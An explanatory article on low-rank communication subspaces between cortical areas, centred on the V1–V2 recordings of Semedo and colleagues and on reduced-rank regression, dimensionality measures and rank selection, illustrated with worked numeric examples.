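# Low-dimensional communication subspaces between cortical areas, and their counterpart in transformers

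## Population activity as a space, and what a low-rank link between two areas is

The cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, consists of many areas, most of which exchange signals with several others. A communication subspace is a small set of activity patterns in one cortical area that predict the activity of a second area. Patterns that predict nothing in the second area are private with respect to it. Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues introduced the term in *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace* (2019), after recording from V1 and V2, two neighbouring areas of the monkey visual cortex, and finding that only a few of V1's patterns predicted V2's activity. Similarly, in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, all components share one long vector, and each takes its input from a limited set of directions in that vector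 and adds its output along another such set. The same linear algebra underlies both cases, and an example with seven neurons can illustrate most of it.

### Activity as a point in a space

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An experimenter with electrodes in an area counts each neuron's spikes in a short window and gets a list of numbers, one per neuron. (Semedo's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain*, which contains the V1–V2 work, used windows of 100 milliseconds.) With three neurons the list might be (5, 3, 2). If each neuron has its own axis, this list is a point five steps along the first axis, three along the second and two along the third. The space these axes span is called the activity space. A hundred neurons make a space with a hundred axes, which is impossible to picture, but facts about lines, planes and right angles in three dimensions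 have counterparts there.

A dimension of this space is a direction, and a direction is a pattern of relative activity across the neurons. The direction (1, 1, 0) stands for neurons 1 and 2 rising together while neuron 3 stays put; (1, −1, 0) stands for neuron 1 rising by as much as neuron 2 falls. So a dimension is generally not a neuron. One pattern can involve every neuron in the recording, and one neuron takes part in many patterns. To find how much of a pattern the population shows at a given moment, multiply each neuron's activity by its entry in the pattern and add up. The point (5, 3, 2) scores 5 + 3 = 8 along (1, 1, 0) and 5 − 3 = 2 along (1, −1, 0). (Textbooks also divide by the length of the pattern; the whole numbers are easier to follow.)

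A subspace is the set of all points one can reach by combining a few directions. One direction gives a line and two give a plane, each passing through the origin, where the axes meet.

Over a recording, the point representing the population's activity traces out a cloud, which is rarely round. Neurons whose activity tends to rise and fall together stretch the cloud along the pattern they share. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the points spread most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those already found, until no axes remain. In a cloud shaped like a flattened cigar, the first principal component runs along the length, the second across the width, and the third through the thickness. The components are the eigenvectors of the neurons' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. The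 leading components are the population's dominant dimensions. According to the review *Multiregion neuronal activity*, far fewer dimensions than neurons account for most of the variance in the firing of hundreds of neurons, across many brain areas and tasks.

### A link of rank two, worked through

Now let the three neurons be the source and add a target of four neurons. The two words name roles in a prediction, the activity one predicts from and the activity one predicts; signals may run either way. Suppose the target's activity depends on the source's like this:

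y1 = x1 + x2
y2 = x3
y3 = x1 + x2 + x3
y4 = 2·x3

Every source neuron feeds at least two target neurons, but the target area's activity depends on only two quantities, the sum x1 + x2 and x3, as four source patterns show.

| Source (x1, x2, x3) | x1 + x2 | x3 | Target (y1, y2, y3, y4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 2) | 8 | 2 | (8, 2, 10, 4) |
| (6, 2, 2) | 8 | 2 | (8, 2, 10, 4) |
| (6, 4, 2) | 10 | 2 | (10, 2, 12, 4) |
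| (5, 3, 3) | 8 | 3 | (8, 3, 11, 6) |

Moving from (5, 3, 2) to (6, 2, 2) is one step along (1, −1, 0), and it changes no target neuron's activity. A step from (5, 3, 2) along (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) changes the activity of at least one target neuron.

The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary, here two. Its null space is the set of input directions that it sends to zero, here the line through (1, −1, 0). If a lamp shone along that line, the point representing the source's activity would cast a shadow on the plane perpendicular to the beam. The target's activity depends only on where the shadow falls, so moving the point along the beam doesn't affect the target. The rank and the dimension of the null space add up to the number of source neurons, so a rank-2 map from 100 neurons has a 98-dimensional null space.

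*Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025), a tutorial with a map of the same shape (three neurons to four, rank 2), gives the general form as y = Wᵀx + ε, where W holds the weights and ε is noise. When the link has rank r, W can be written as a product UVᵀ of two matrices with r columns each. In the example, the columns of U are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the columns of V are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2). U turns three source activities into two numbers, and V spreads those two numbers over four target neurons. Apart from noise, y3 always equals y1 + y2 and y4 is always twice y2, so the source can move the target only within a plane of its four-dimensional activity space.

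Raising the activity of either neuron in the example alone changes the target. The target stays the same only when a rise in one neuron is balanced by a fall in the other. Byron Yu of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-led the V1–V2 study, likewise explains in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* that a communication subspace depends on how the connection weights combine, and that one can exist whether or not every neuron projects to the other area.

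A pattern's variance also doesn't determine how much it affects the target. Suppose the source's variance is 9 along (1, −1, 0), and 1 along each of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first principal component is then (1, −1, 0), which accounts for 9/11, or 82 per cent, of the variance. Someone who studied the source alone would call this its most important pattern, but it lies entirely in the null space.

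In a real recording the weights are unknown, so researchers estimate them from the joint activity, usually with reduced-rank regression, which is linear regression with a cap on the rank of the weight matrix. Activity along the private dimensions found this way does not help predict the recorded target neurons. This is a weaker claim than the algebraic result that activity along (1, −1, 0) has no effect on the target area.

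### Why the stimulus stays fixed

Estimating a link between two areas requires activity in the source area to vary. Changing the stimulus produces that variation, but it can also make the areas look linked when they aren't. For example, a V1 neuron and a V2 neuron may both respond best to vertical stripes. If the screen alternates between vertical and horizontal stripes, the two neurons' activity will rise and fall together even if no fibre joins the two areas, because the stimulus drives both.

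Experimenters show the same picture many times. A neuron might fire 12, 9, 15, 8 and 11 spikes on five identical presentations. Subtracting the average of 11 leaves +1, −2, +4, −3 and 0, which are the neuron's trial-to-trial fluctuations. Fluctuations that two areas share cannot come from a change of stimulus, because the stimulus was the same on every trial.

In practice the subtraction is finer than that, because a response changes over time after the picture appears. Semedo subtracted each neuron's average separately for every 100-millisecond bin and every orientation of the stripes. He then shuffled the trials, keeping each bin at its place in time, so that V1 activity from one presentation was paired with V2 activity from another. The accuracy of predicting V2 from V1 fell to zero, so the original prediction depended on activity specific to each presentation, not on the average time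 course.

Another reason for the procedure is that V2 probably combines its inputs from V1 non-linearly, which a linear map can only approximate. The approximation is much better for small departures from one average response, just as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight.

Wu and Pillow consider the subtraction appropriate if stimulus information reaches the target by a route that bypasses the source. If the source passes that information on, the subtraction removes part of the communication being studied. They see no single correct choice and ask researchers to state which one they made. Fixing the stimulus removes it as a common cause, but a third area that fluctuates from trial to trial and feeds both recorded areas would still make them vary together.

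### Low-dimensional compared with what

Papers that call neural activity "low-dimensional" use different standards of comparison. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, argues that much of the dispute over whether neural activity is high- or low-dimensional comes from people using "dimensionality" for different quantities. The ambient dimensionality is the number of recorded neurons. The embedding dimensionality is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the activity, which principal component analysis estimates. The intrinsic dimensionality is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface where the activity lies. Perich illustrates the difference with a printed sheet of paper folded into a crane. The crane takes up three dimensions, but the sheet still has two, and one has to unfold it to read the text.

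Perich's measured example is grid cells, neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations as the animal moves. The recordings covered more than a hundred cells. Principal component analysis showed that their activity lay mostly in about six dimensions, and a non-linear method showed that within those six it lay on a torus, the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut. More than a hundred, six and two are all correct counts of the activity's dimensions, and in Perich's view none of them is best for every purpose.

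These three numbers describe the activity of one population. The rank of a link between two populations is most comparable to the embedding count, because it is the number of linear directions the regression uses. If the signals passing between two areas lay on a curved surface, the rank would be the number of linear dimensions the surface spans, which could exceed the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it.

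A link's rank also cannot exceed the number of source neurons, the number of target neurons, or the number of dimensions in which either population varies, however the areas are connected. In Semedo's extreme case, all target neurons respond identically, so a single source dimension would predict every one of them. A small rank is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. For this reason, the V1–V2 study also predicted a second group of V1 neurons from the same source neurons. Predicting V2 took fewer dimensions than predicting those V1 neurons. Semedo claims only this difference, not that the number of dimensions is an absolute property of the link. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* compares the rank with both the number of neurons and the rank within V1. In its circuit model, with 30 source and 30 target neurons,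 the link between areas had far fewer than 30 dimensions, and also fewer than the link within V1.

The amount and variety of data also affect how many dimensions one finds. Semedo expected the estimate to depend on how many neurons and trials a recording contains. However, *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, which compares monkey visual cortex with simulated networks, reports that tens of neurons are enough to identify dominant patterns that also hold for larger parts of the network. Limited variety is a harder problem. Perich thinks we should probably expect low dimensionality given the narrow range of typical laboratory tasks, and Wu and Pillow point out that a link can be low-dimensional for each stimulus but high-dimensional over all of them. If ten stimuli each involved their own two source dimensions, the link as a whole could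 need up to twenty.

Rank counts every dimension equally, regardless of how much variance it carries. Wu and Pillow describe a rank-10 link in which two dimensions carry 95 per cent of the predicted variance, and suggest calling its effective dimensionality close to two. The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², is a graded measure of dimensionality, where the λ are the variances of the predicted target activity along its principal components. It equals 1 when a single dimension carries all the variance and equals the rank when all dimensions carry the same amount. In the seven-neuron example, if the three source neurons fluctuate independently with variance 1, the two non-zero λ are about 6.7 and 3.3. The ratio is 100/56, or about 1.8, slightly below the rank of 2.

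### Why an area might pass on only part of its activity

V1 sends fibres to V2 and to several other areas, which need different information. In the Simons Foundation article, Yu gives the example of an area that holds information about both the colour and the movement of an object and has to send each to a different place. The area could use a separate group of neurons for each destination, or it could use the same neurons with a different pattern of activity for each.

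Suppose the example has a second target, with neurons z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x3, where the minus sign stands for net suppression. The pattern (1, −1, 0), which has no effect on the first target, changes z1. The pattern (1, 1, 0) affects the first target but not the second. Neurons 1 and 2 affect both targets, and which target responds depends on whether their activity changes in the same direction or in opposite directions. A pattern is therefore private only with respect to a particular target.

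Semedo simulated this arrangement with three source neurons and two target areas, each responding only to activity within its own plane of the source's activity space. Fluctuations perpendicular to the first area's plane changed activity in the second area but not the first, and fluctuations perpendicular to the second area's plane did the reverse. When he instead drew the weights at random from the whole space, neither area had a private dimension, and the same fluctuations reached both. The simulation shows that this weighting is enough for selective routing, but he built the planes in by hand, so recordings are needed to test whether cortex routes signals this way.

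In a space of three neurons, two planes through the same point always share at least a line, so some activity has to reach both targets, as x3 does above. A space of a hundred neurons has room for fifty planes, all at right angles to one another, so in principle fifty targets could each respond to two patterns of their own without overlap.

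## The V1–V2 experiment that defined the communication subspace

Semedo's simulation shows that selective routing is possible if the right planes exist. Semedo and colleagues looked for such a plane in recordings from monkeys. Their case rests on four claims:

- V1 activity predicts V2's fluctuations about as well as it predicts those of other V1 neurons.
- Predicting V2 takes fewer V1 dimensions.
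- Those dimensions are not V1's dominant ones.
- The small number of dimensions does not come from a small number of V1 neurons sending fibres to V2.

If all four hold, V1's activity can change a lot without a matching change in V2, and whether V2 changes depends on the pattern of activity across V1's neurons. Semedo and colleagues then propose that cortex uses this arrangement to route signals. The fullest account of the analyses is Semedo's thesis, which he finished while the paper was under review.

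### What they recorded

V1 and V2 are the two largest areas of the macaque's visual cortex, and they are densely connected in both directions. Adam Kohn co-led the study with Yu and Christian Machens, and his group recorded from both areas at once in three macaques. The monkeys were under an opioid anaesthetic, and a muscle relaxant kept their eyes still. A fixed array of 96 electrodes covered a patch of V1. To reach V2, the experimenters lowered movable electrodes through V1 and the white matter beneath it.

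Electrode depth mattered because cortical layers differ in what they send and receive. The V1 electrodes sat in layers that send fibres to other areas (2/3 and 4B), and the V2 electrodes sat in the middle layers, where most of those fibres end. Neurons in the two areas also responded to nearly the same part of the visual field, with receptive fields centred 0.58 degrees apart on average. Matching the layers and receptive fields makes it more likely that the recorded neurons are connected, but doesn't establish that any particular pair is. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model*, which analysed recordings of this kind with 111 V1 and 37 V2 neurons, reports that the pathway between these layers supplies about 95 per cent of the fibres entering V2.

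In two of the three animals, the group recorded at two nearby places in V2, for a total of five sessions. Each session included 88 to 159 V1 neurons (113 on average) and 24 to 37 V2 neurons (29 on average). Some of these "neurons" are small clusters of cells that the electrodes could not separate.

The stimulus was a grating of drifting stripes in one of eight orientations. Each orientation appeared 400 times for 1.28 seconds, with 1.5 seconds of blank screen between presentations. Semedo counted spikes in ten consecutive 100-millisecond bins, starting 160 milliseconds after the grating appeared, so each orientation gave 4,000 paired observations of V1 and V2. He subtracted the average responses and analysed each orientation in each session separately, which gave 40 data sets.

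The 40 data sets are not fully independent, because each of the five sessions contributed eight from the same neurons. Semedo treated them as independent in his main statistical tests, but he also repeated the tests on the five session averages. The differences stayed significant, except for a small one in how well V1 predicted the two targets. The sample is still small, with five sessions from three animals.

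### The held-out V1 neurons

To compare V1–V2 interactions with those within V1, Semedo set aside some of the recorded V1 neurons as a second target and used the remaining 64 to 135 to predict the activity of both that group and the V2 neurons.

The held-out V1 neurons matched the V2 neurons in number and firing rate. Within each range of firing rates, Semedo took the same number of neurons from both areas, limited by the area that had fewer. If V2 had four neurons firing between 5 and 10 spikes a second and V1 had twenty, he used all four from V2 and drew four of the twenty at random. A linear model generally predicts spike counts better when neurons fire more, so without this matching, a more active target would look more closely linked to the source. The matched groups had 15 to 31 neurons each, 22 on average. Because the draw was random, he repeated it 25 times and averaged the results.

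The held-out V1 neurons were recorded on the same array as the source neurons and are intermingled with them, so the V1–V1 link isn't a pathway between areas, as the V1–V2 link is. It is a baseline for how many dimensions the method finds when the target is an ordinary group of cortical neurons with the same size and firing rate as the V2 group.

### How well V1 predicts each target

The fluctuations of a V1 neuron and a V2 neuron had an average correlation of only 0.07, the same as for two V1 neurons. A single V1 neuron explained 1.35 per cent of the variance of a V2 neuron and 1.11 per cent for a held-out V1 neuron. Linear regression on the whole source group, tested on data left out of the fit, explained 15.2 per cent for V2 and 12.9 per cent for held-out V1.

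To put the 15 per cent in context, Semedo used simulations to estimate how accurate the predictions could be. In one, he computed the target's firing rates directly from the recorded V1 activity and added only the randomness of spike generation (Poisson noise, whose variance equals the mean count). Accuracy on the real data was 70 per cent of accuracy on the simulated data for V2, and 95 per cent for held-out V1. In another, each target neuron was an exact weighted sum of a large source population, with no noise, but the regression had access to only 100 of the source neurons. It explained 19 per cent of the variance when the population had 1,000 neurons and 11 per cent when it had 5,000. Predictions from a recording that samples a small part of V2's input should therefore not be expected to do much better than 15 per cent.

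Similar strength matters because a weak link tends to look low-dimensional. A dimension that carries little signal does not improve predictions on left-out data, so the method drops it. The effect appeared in five further sessions, where the receptive fields in V1 and V2 were on average 3.7 degrees apart, which makes direct connections less likely. V1 then explained only 6 per cent of V2's variance, and a single dimension was enough in 29 of 40 data sets. In the main recordings, V1 predicted V2 at least as well as it predicted held-out V1, so weak prediction does not explain the small number of dimensions there.

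### How many dimensions the prediction needs

Semedo increased the regression's rank one step at a time and chose the smallest rank whose accuracy on left-out data was within one standard error of the best. In one example data set, predicting V2 activity took two dimensions and predicting held-out V1 activity took six. Across all 40 data sets, the averages were 2.2 for V2 and 3.5 for V1. Limiting the rank barely reduced accuracy for V2, where the low-rank model explained 15.0 per cent of the variance and the unrestricted model 15.2 per cent.

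Predicting V2 took fewer source dimensions than predicting held-out V1, even though V2's activity was more complex. Semedo measured this complexity with factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but keeps only the variance that neurons share. V2 had 5.0 shared dimensions and held-out V1 had 3.7. The prediction of held-out V1 thus used about as many source dimensions as the target had of its own, whereas the prediction of V2 used fewer than half as many as V2 had. The same gap appears in several variants of the analysis.

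| Analysis | V1 dimensions needed for V2 | V1 dimensions needed for held-out V1 | V2's own dimensions | Held-out V1's own dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Only sessions in which V2's receptive fields lay as close to the source's as held-out V1's did | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Held-out V1 neurons chosen for poor overlap with the source | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
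| All eight orientations together | 5.2 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 9.1 |

The second and third rows address a possible flaw in the control. Held-out V1 neurons had receptive fields closer to the source neurons' than V2 neurons did (0.17 degrees away against 0.58), which might by itself make the interaction within V1 higher-dimensional. Correcting for this difference in either of two ways did not remove the gap in dimensionality.

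Semedo also checked whether the two or so dimensions predicted only two or three V2 neurons, with one dimension for each. He removed the three V2 neurons that V1 predicted best and repeated the analysis, and the average stayed at 2.2 dimensions.

A linear method could also undercount the dimensions if V2 depended on V1 more nonlinearly than V1 neurons depend on one another. Semedo and co-workers developed distance covariance analysis, which finds dimensions with linear or nonlinear relationships. After they subtracted the linear prediction from V2's activity, this method still found a dependence on V1, so the relationship is partly nonlinear. However, the V1 dimensions involved lay within those that reduced-rank regression had already found.

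With only 100 of the 400 trials, the method found about one dimension for each target. As Semedo used more trials, both counts rose and the gap between them widened. A later reanalysis also found more dimensions.

Pooling the eight orientations raised the dimension count for V2 from 2.2 to 5.2. Part of the rise may come from having eight times as much data, and part from real differences between orientations. Semedo found some such differences. V1 dimensions fitted to one grating were about 75 per cent as accurate for the grating at right angles to it as that grating's own dimensions, so the dimensions for different gratings overlap heavily but are not identical.

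### What the term covers

Semedo calls the dimensions of V1 activity that predict V2's fluctuations predictive dimensions. The communication subspace is the span of these dimensions. In the notation W = UVᵀ, it is the span of U's columns. U has the fewest columns needed to predict V2 as well as the unrestricted regression does, within one standard error.

If a communication subspace only required that most source dimensions predict nothing in the target, the V1–V1 link would have one too. Its source had about 90 neurons on average, and 3.5 dimensions predicted the held-out neurons. Semedo applies the term to the V1–V2 link because the number of predictive dimensions there is also smaller than the number of dimensions in the target's own activity. The data support the claim that the V1–V1 link has about as many dimensions as a target of that size allows. This is weaker than the Simons Foundation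 article's statement that groups of neurons within V1 share all their information with each other.

### Which V1 dimensions predict V2

A link with few dimensions could still carry most of V1's activity if V2 followed V1's largest fluctuations and missed only the small ones. To test this, Semedo used factor analysis to find V1's dominant dimensions, then predicted each target from them, starting with the most dominant one and adding the others in order.

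Reduced-rank regression chooses its dimensions to predict the target, so the dominant dimensions will usually do somewhat worse. The held-out V1 neurons are the baseline for this gap, and for them the dominant dimensions did nearly as well as the predictive ones. For V2, it almost always took more dominant dimensions to match the accuracy of a given number of predictive ones.

Semedo also compared the two sets of predictive dimensions by deleting part of the source activity and predicting again. If neurons 1 and 2 tend to fire together, removing neuron 1 leaves much of its information in neuron 2, even though their axes are at right angles. Semedo therefore kept only dimensions v whose activity is uncorrelated with that of the deleted ones. This requires UᵀΣv = 0, where the columns of U are the deleted dimensions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the source neurons.

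| Deleted from the source activity | Accuracy left for V2 | Accuracy left for held-out V1 |
|---|---|---|
| The dimensions that predict V2 | none | 31% |
| The same number of dimensions that best predict held-out V1 | 24% | 6% |

Semedo concludes that the V1 dimensions that predict V2 are not aligned with those that predict held-out V1 activity. The two sets differ, but they overlap a good deal, because deleting the two or so dimensions that predict V2 removed about 70 per cent of the accuracy for held-out V1.

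Under anaesthesia, the activity of whole populations may rise and fall together. This shared fluctuation would be a single, large dimension of V1 activity, so it could produce a one-dimensional interaction with V2 along V1's most dominant dimension. The sessions with distant receptive fields look much like this. They usually had one predictive dimension, and V1's dominant dimensions predicted V2 activity about as well. The main recordings mostly needed more than one dimension, and not the dominant ones, so a shared fluctuation cannot explain them alone.

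The mismatch also depends on the presence of a visual stimulus. In the blank intervals between gratings, V1's dominant dimensions predicted V2 activity about as well as the predictive dimensions did.

### Whether a few projecting neurons explain it

Only a fraction of the neurons in V1's output layers send fibres to V2. If V2 depended on just three of the recorded V1 neurons, for example, the interaction between the areas would have at most three dimensions, and the subspace would be a trivial consequence of the wiring.

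Semedo first looked at the regression weights. If only a few V1 neurons accounted for the interaction with V2, a few weights would be large and the rest close to zero, but the weights varied broadly and showed no sign of forming two groups. This check is weaker than it looks, because a neuron that sends no signals to V2 can still get a large weight if its activity fluctuates with that of neurons that do.

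His simulation is better evidence. It had 10,000 source neurons, of which 5 per cent projected to 30 target neurons with random weights. The regression used 100 randomly chosen source neurons, so on average five of them projected to the target. It found 15.6 dimensions, and 15.2 in a version in which every source neuron projected. The regression can find more dimensions than there are projecting neurons in the sample because the other sampled neurons fluctuate together with projecting neurons outside the sample, and so carry information about them. These shared fluctuations also make the weights hard to interpret.

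The simulation resembled the recordings only when Semedo built every target neuron's weights from the same five basic patterns. The regression then found 4.6 dimensions, and the dominant dimensions became poor predictors because the five patterns pointed in random directions relative to them. In this model at least, having few projecting neurons is not enough to reproduce the recordings, and the weights themselves have to be low-rank.

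### From the subspace to selective routing

Semedo and colleagues propose in their published abstract that the communication subspace "may be a general, population-level mechanism" for routing activity selectively between areas. In an older theory, communication through coherence, signals pass effectively when two areas oscillate in step, so that spikes from one arrive while the other is most excitable. Semedo and colleagues see two advantages in the subspace. It needs only synaptic weights of the right form, with no coordinated rhythm. The same source neurons can also serve several targets through different activity patterns, while it is unclear whether they could follow several rhythms at once.

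The experiment did not test routing. Routing requires at least two targets that depend on different activity patterns in the same source, and the group recorded only one downstream area in each animal. The held-out V1 neurons come closest to a second target, and the patterns that predict them partly differ from those that predict V2, but they are in the same area as the source neurons.

The regression also pairs V1 and V2 spike counts from the same 100-millisecond bin, so it cannot show whether V1's activity came first. Nor does it rule out common input from a third area. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* calls what such a regression finds an "additive interaction subspace" rather than a "communication subspace".

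Semedo used two further sets of recordings to test whether the mechanism is general. In one anaesthetised monkey, with 130 neurons recorded in V1 and 18 in V2, the stimulus was a 30-second natural movie shown 300 times. Predicting V2 activity again took consistently fewer dimensions than that activity had, while predicting held-out V1 activity took about as many as it had. The result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to gratings, though this evidence comes from a single animal.

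The other set was recorded from V1 and V4 in two awake monkeys as they judged the orientation of a grating. V4 is a later visual area that also receives direct input from V1. Semedo selected 32 of 145 sessions so that the V4 neurons and the held-out V1 neurons were similar in complexity and in how well V1 predicted them. Predicting V4 required 0.66 V1 dimensions on average, compared with 1.04 for held-out V1, so the procedure kept no V1 dimension in at least a third of the V4 fits.

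These populations were small, with 16 V1 neurons on average. When Semedo reduced the V1–V2 data to the same size, the gap there also shrank, to 1.16 versus 1.44 dimensions, so small samples may well explain the weak result. He takes the awake recordings to rule out anaesthesia as an explanation. They do show a difference in the same direction, but both sides of the comparison have only about one dimension, so the recordings provide little evidence about whether V1 and V4 share a subspace like the one between V1 and V2.

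*Researchers Discover Information Bottlenecks Between Brain Areas* (Durham, 2019) quotes Yu as saying that communication subspaces "might be a general mechanism", and that researchers had so far studied them only in visual and motor cortex. The motor work, by Kaufman and colleagues, related trial-averaged activity in motor cortex to the muscles, so it did not examine fluctuations shared by two cortical areas.

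The experiment also did not test whether the subspace matters for behaviour, as Semedo acknowledges. He suggests that attention might work by aligning a source area's activity better with the subspace for the relevant target area, and that learning might do the same or change the subspace itself. In the Simons Foundation article, Kohn suggests looking at trials on which an animal makes a mistake, to see whether activity failed to reach the next area because it was poorly aligned with the subspace.

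## Estimating the subspace and counting its dimensions

In the V1–V2 study, the main estimates were 2.2 source dimensions for V2 and 3.5 for held-out V1. The same recording can give different estimates if researchers limit the rank in another way, choose it by another rule, or prepare the spike counts differently. Wu and Pillow's tutorial explains the mathematics of the estimation procedure and most of the choices researchers face when using it.

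### Reduced-rank regression in three steps

Suppose an experimenter has T paired observations of m source neurons and n target neurons. Table X holds the source activity, with one row per observation and one column per neuron, and table Y holds the target activity in the same layout. For one orientation in one of Semedo's sessions, both tables have 4,000 rows, and X has about 90 columns and Y about 22. A linear prediction of Y has the form XW, where W holds one weight for each pair of source and target neurons, about 2,000 in this example.

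Reduced-rank regression finds the W of rank r that minimises ‖Y − XW‖², the squared prediction error summed over all target neurons and observations. The calculation has three steps:

1. Ignore the limit on rank and compute the ordinary least-squares weights, W_LS = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.
2. Compute the prediction these weights make, Ŷ = XW_LS, and find its principal components. These are the eigenvectors of ŶᵀŶ = W_LSᵀXᵀXW_LS. Put the top r of them into the columns of a matrix V_r.
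3. Project the weights onto those components: W_RRR = W_LS V_r V_rᵀ.

The principal components in step 2 are patterns across the target neurons, and they describe the predicted activity rather than the recorded activity. Multiplying by V_r V_rᵀ keeps only the part of the prediction that lies along the top r patterns. Setting U = W_LS V_r and V = V_r gives the form W = UVᵀ. The r columns of U are patterns across the source neurons, which Semedo and *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics* call the predictive dimensions.

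These steps give the best possible answer because the error splits into two parts. Least squares leaves a residual, Y − XW_LS, that is uncorrelated with every source neuron. For any other weights W, therefore,

‖Y − XW‖² = ‖Y − XW_LS‖² + ‖XW_LS − XW‖².

The first term does not depend on W, so the remaining task is to bring XW as close as possible to the least-squares prediction using only r dimensions. Principal component analysis solves this problem.

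The data determine the product UVᵀ but not U and V individually, because V can undo any invertible mixing of U's columns. For example, doubling U and halving V leaves the predictions unchanged. Two laboratories could therefore publish different "communication dimensions" from the same fit, although both sets would span the same subspace.

Wu and Pillow derive the method from a model with Gaussian noise, but they stress that it minimises the squared error of a linear prediction whatever the noise distribution, so it also applies to spike counts. If the true relationship is nonlinear, the method gives the best linear approximation to it.

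### Why truncating the weights gives a different answer

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which links one source pattern to one target pattern with a certain strength. Keeping the r strongest pieces of W_LS gives the rank-r matrix closest to it, but not necessarily the one that predicts best, because the target variance that a piece explains is its squared strength times the variance of the source along its source pattern.

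Suppose a source has two orthogonal directions of activity, A and B. Activity along A has variance 1 and drives target neuron 1 with a weight of 2, so it explains 2² × 1 = 4 units of target variance. Activity along B has variance 9 and drives target neuron 2 with a weight of 1, so it explains 1² × 9 = 9 units. If only one dimension is allowed, truncation keeps A because its weight is larger, and accounts for 4 of the 13 units. Reduced-rank regression keeps B and accounts for 9.

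The difference arises because the least-squares weights form a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, but the covariance matrix of the prediction is diagonal with entries 4 and 9. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix points along target neuron 2, so the projection in step 3 removes everything that A contributes.

Truncation and reduced-rank regression agree when the source varies equally in all directions. With a variance of 1 along both A and B, A would explain 4 and B would explain 1, and both methods would keep A. Cortical activity varies much more along some dimensions than others, so the two methods can disagree on real recordings.

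The same example shows that a link's effective dimensionality depends on the source's activity as well as on the link's weights. With explained variances of 9 and 4, the participation ratio is 13²/(9² + 4²) = 169/97, or about 1.7. With the same weights but equal source variances, it is 5²/(4² + 1²) = 25/17, or about 1.5.

### Principal components regression and canonical correlation analysis

Two other methods also look for a low-dimensional link between populations. To compare them, we add to the example a third source direction, C, which has the largest variance but no effect on the target. We also add noise to the target neurons, with variance 1 in neuron 1 and 27 in neuron 2.

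| | Direction A | Direction B | Direction C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the source along it | 1 | 9 | 25 |
| Weight | 2, onto target neuron 1 | 1, onto target neuron 2 | 0 |
| Target variance explained | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total variance of that target neuron | 5 | 36 | none affected |
| Share of that neuron's variance explained | 80% | 25% | none affected |

Principal components regression finds the dominant dimensions of the source without using the target, then predicts the target from the top r of them. Here its first component would be C, which explains nothing in the target. It needs two components to match reduced-rank regression with one, and three to explain all 13 units. The two methods agree if the source's dominant dimensions are also the ones that best predict the target. Semedo's test of whether V1's dominant dimensions predict V2 is essentially this comparison, with factor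 analysis in place of principal components.

Canonical correlation analysis treats the two populations alike. It finds the pair of patterns, one in each population, whose activity is most strongly correlated, however little variance they carry. In the example, activity along A has a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with target neuron 1, and activity along B has a correlation of 0.5 with target neuron 2. The analysis therefore ranks A first, although A explains only 4 of the target's 41 units of variance and B explains 9. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between maximal correlation and predictive accuracy.

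Canonical correlation analysis and reduced-rank regression give the same answer if one first whitens the target, which means transforming its activity to have variance 1 in every direction. In the example, this means dividing each target neuron's activity by its standard deviation. Direction A then explains 0.8 units and B explains 0.25, so reduced-rank regression also picks A.

Wu and Pillow describe an intermediate option that whitens only the noise. Ordinary reduced-rank regression counts an error of one spike equally in every target neuron, even if one neuron is much noisier than another. Their full-covariance version estimates the noise from the residuals and gives noisy directions less weight. In the example, it would compare 4/1 with 9/27 and keep A. In simulations, its advantage over the standard method grew as the noise became more uneven. On a real V1–V2 session, it predicted slightly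 better at ranks above 3. They suspect there was not enough data to estimate the noise covariance well.

Canonical correlation analysis suits cases with no natural source or target. Michelangelo's *What did the left brain say to the right brain?* describes one, in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon recorded from the prefrontal cortex of both hemispheres while animals did a spatial memory task. Their method, pCCA-FA, combines canonical correlation analysis with factor analysis to separate fluctuations shared between the hemispheres from those shared only among neurons on one side. Much of the activity that neurons shared within one hemisphere was also shared with the other, and this common part followed the animal's arousal. A regression from one hemisphere to the other would also have picked up this activity, because regression needs only activity that varies together.

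These methods give different leading dimensions because each optimises something different, so a paper that names the "most important" dimension of a link also has to state the measure.

### Choosing the rank

A higher rank never worsens predictions on the data used for fitting, so researchers choose the rank by cross-validation. They typically split the observations into ten parts, fit the weights on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The usual score is R² = 1 − RSS/TSS, where RSS is the sum of squared prediction errors and TSS is the sum of squared deviations of the target from its mean. As the rank rises, R² on the test data first climbs, then falls once further dimensions mostly describe noise in the fitting data.

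One rule takes the rank at which the curve peaks. Semedo's rule takes the smallest rank whose score is within one standard error of the peak. Suppose the scores for ranks 1 to 6 are 0.120, 0.139, 0.143, 0.144, 0.142 and 0.139, with a standard error of 0.006. The peak is at rank 4, but Semedo's rule accepts any score of at least 0.138, so it returns rank 2. The curve is nearly flat near its top, so a different split of the data can move the peak. Semedo's rule gives a steadier count but leaves out dimensions that carry only a little variance.

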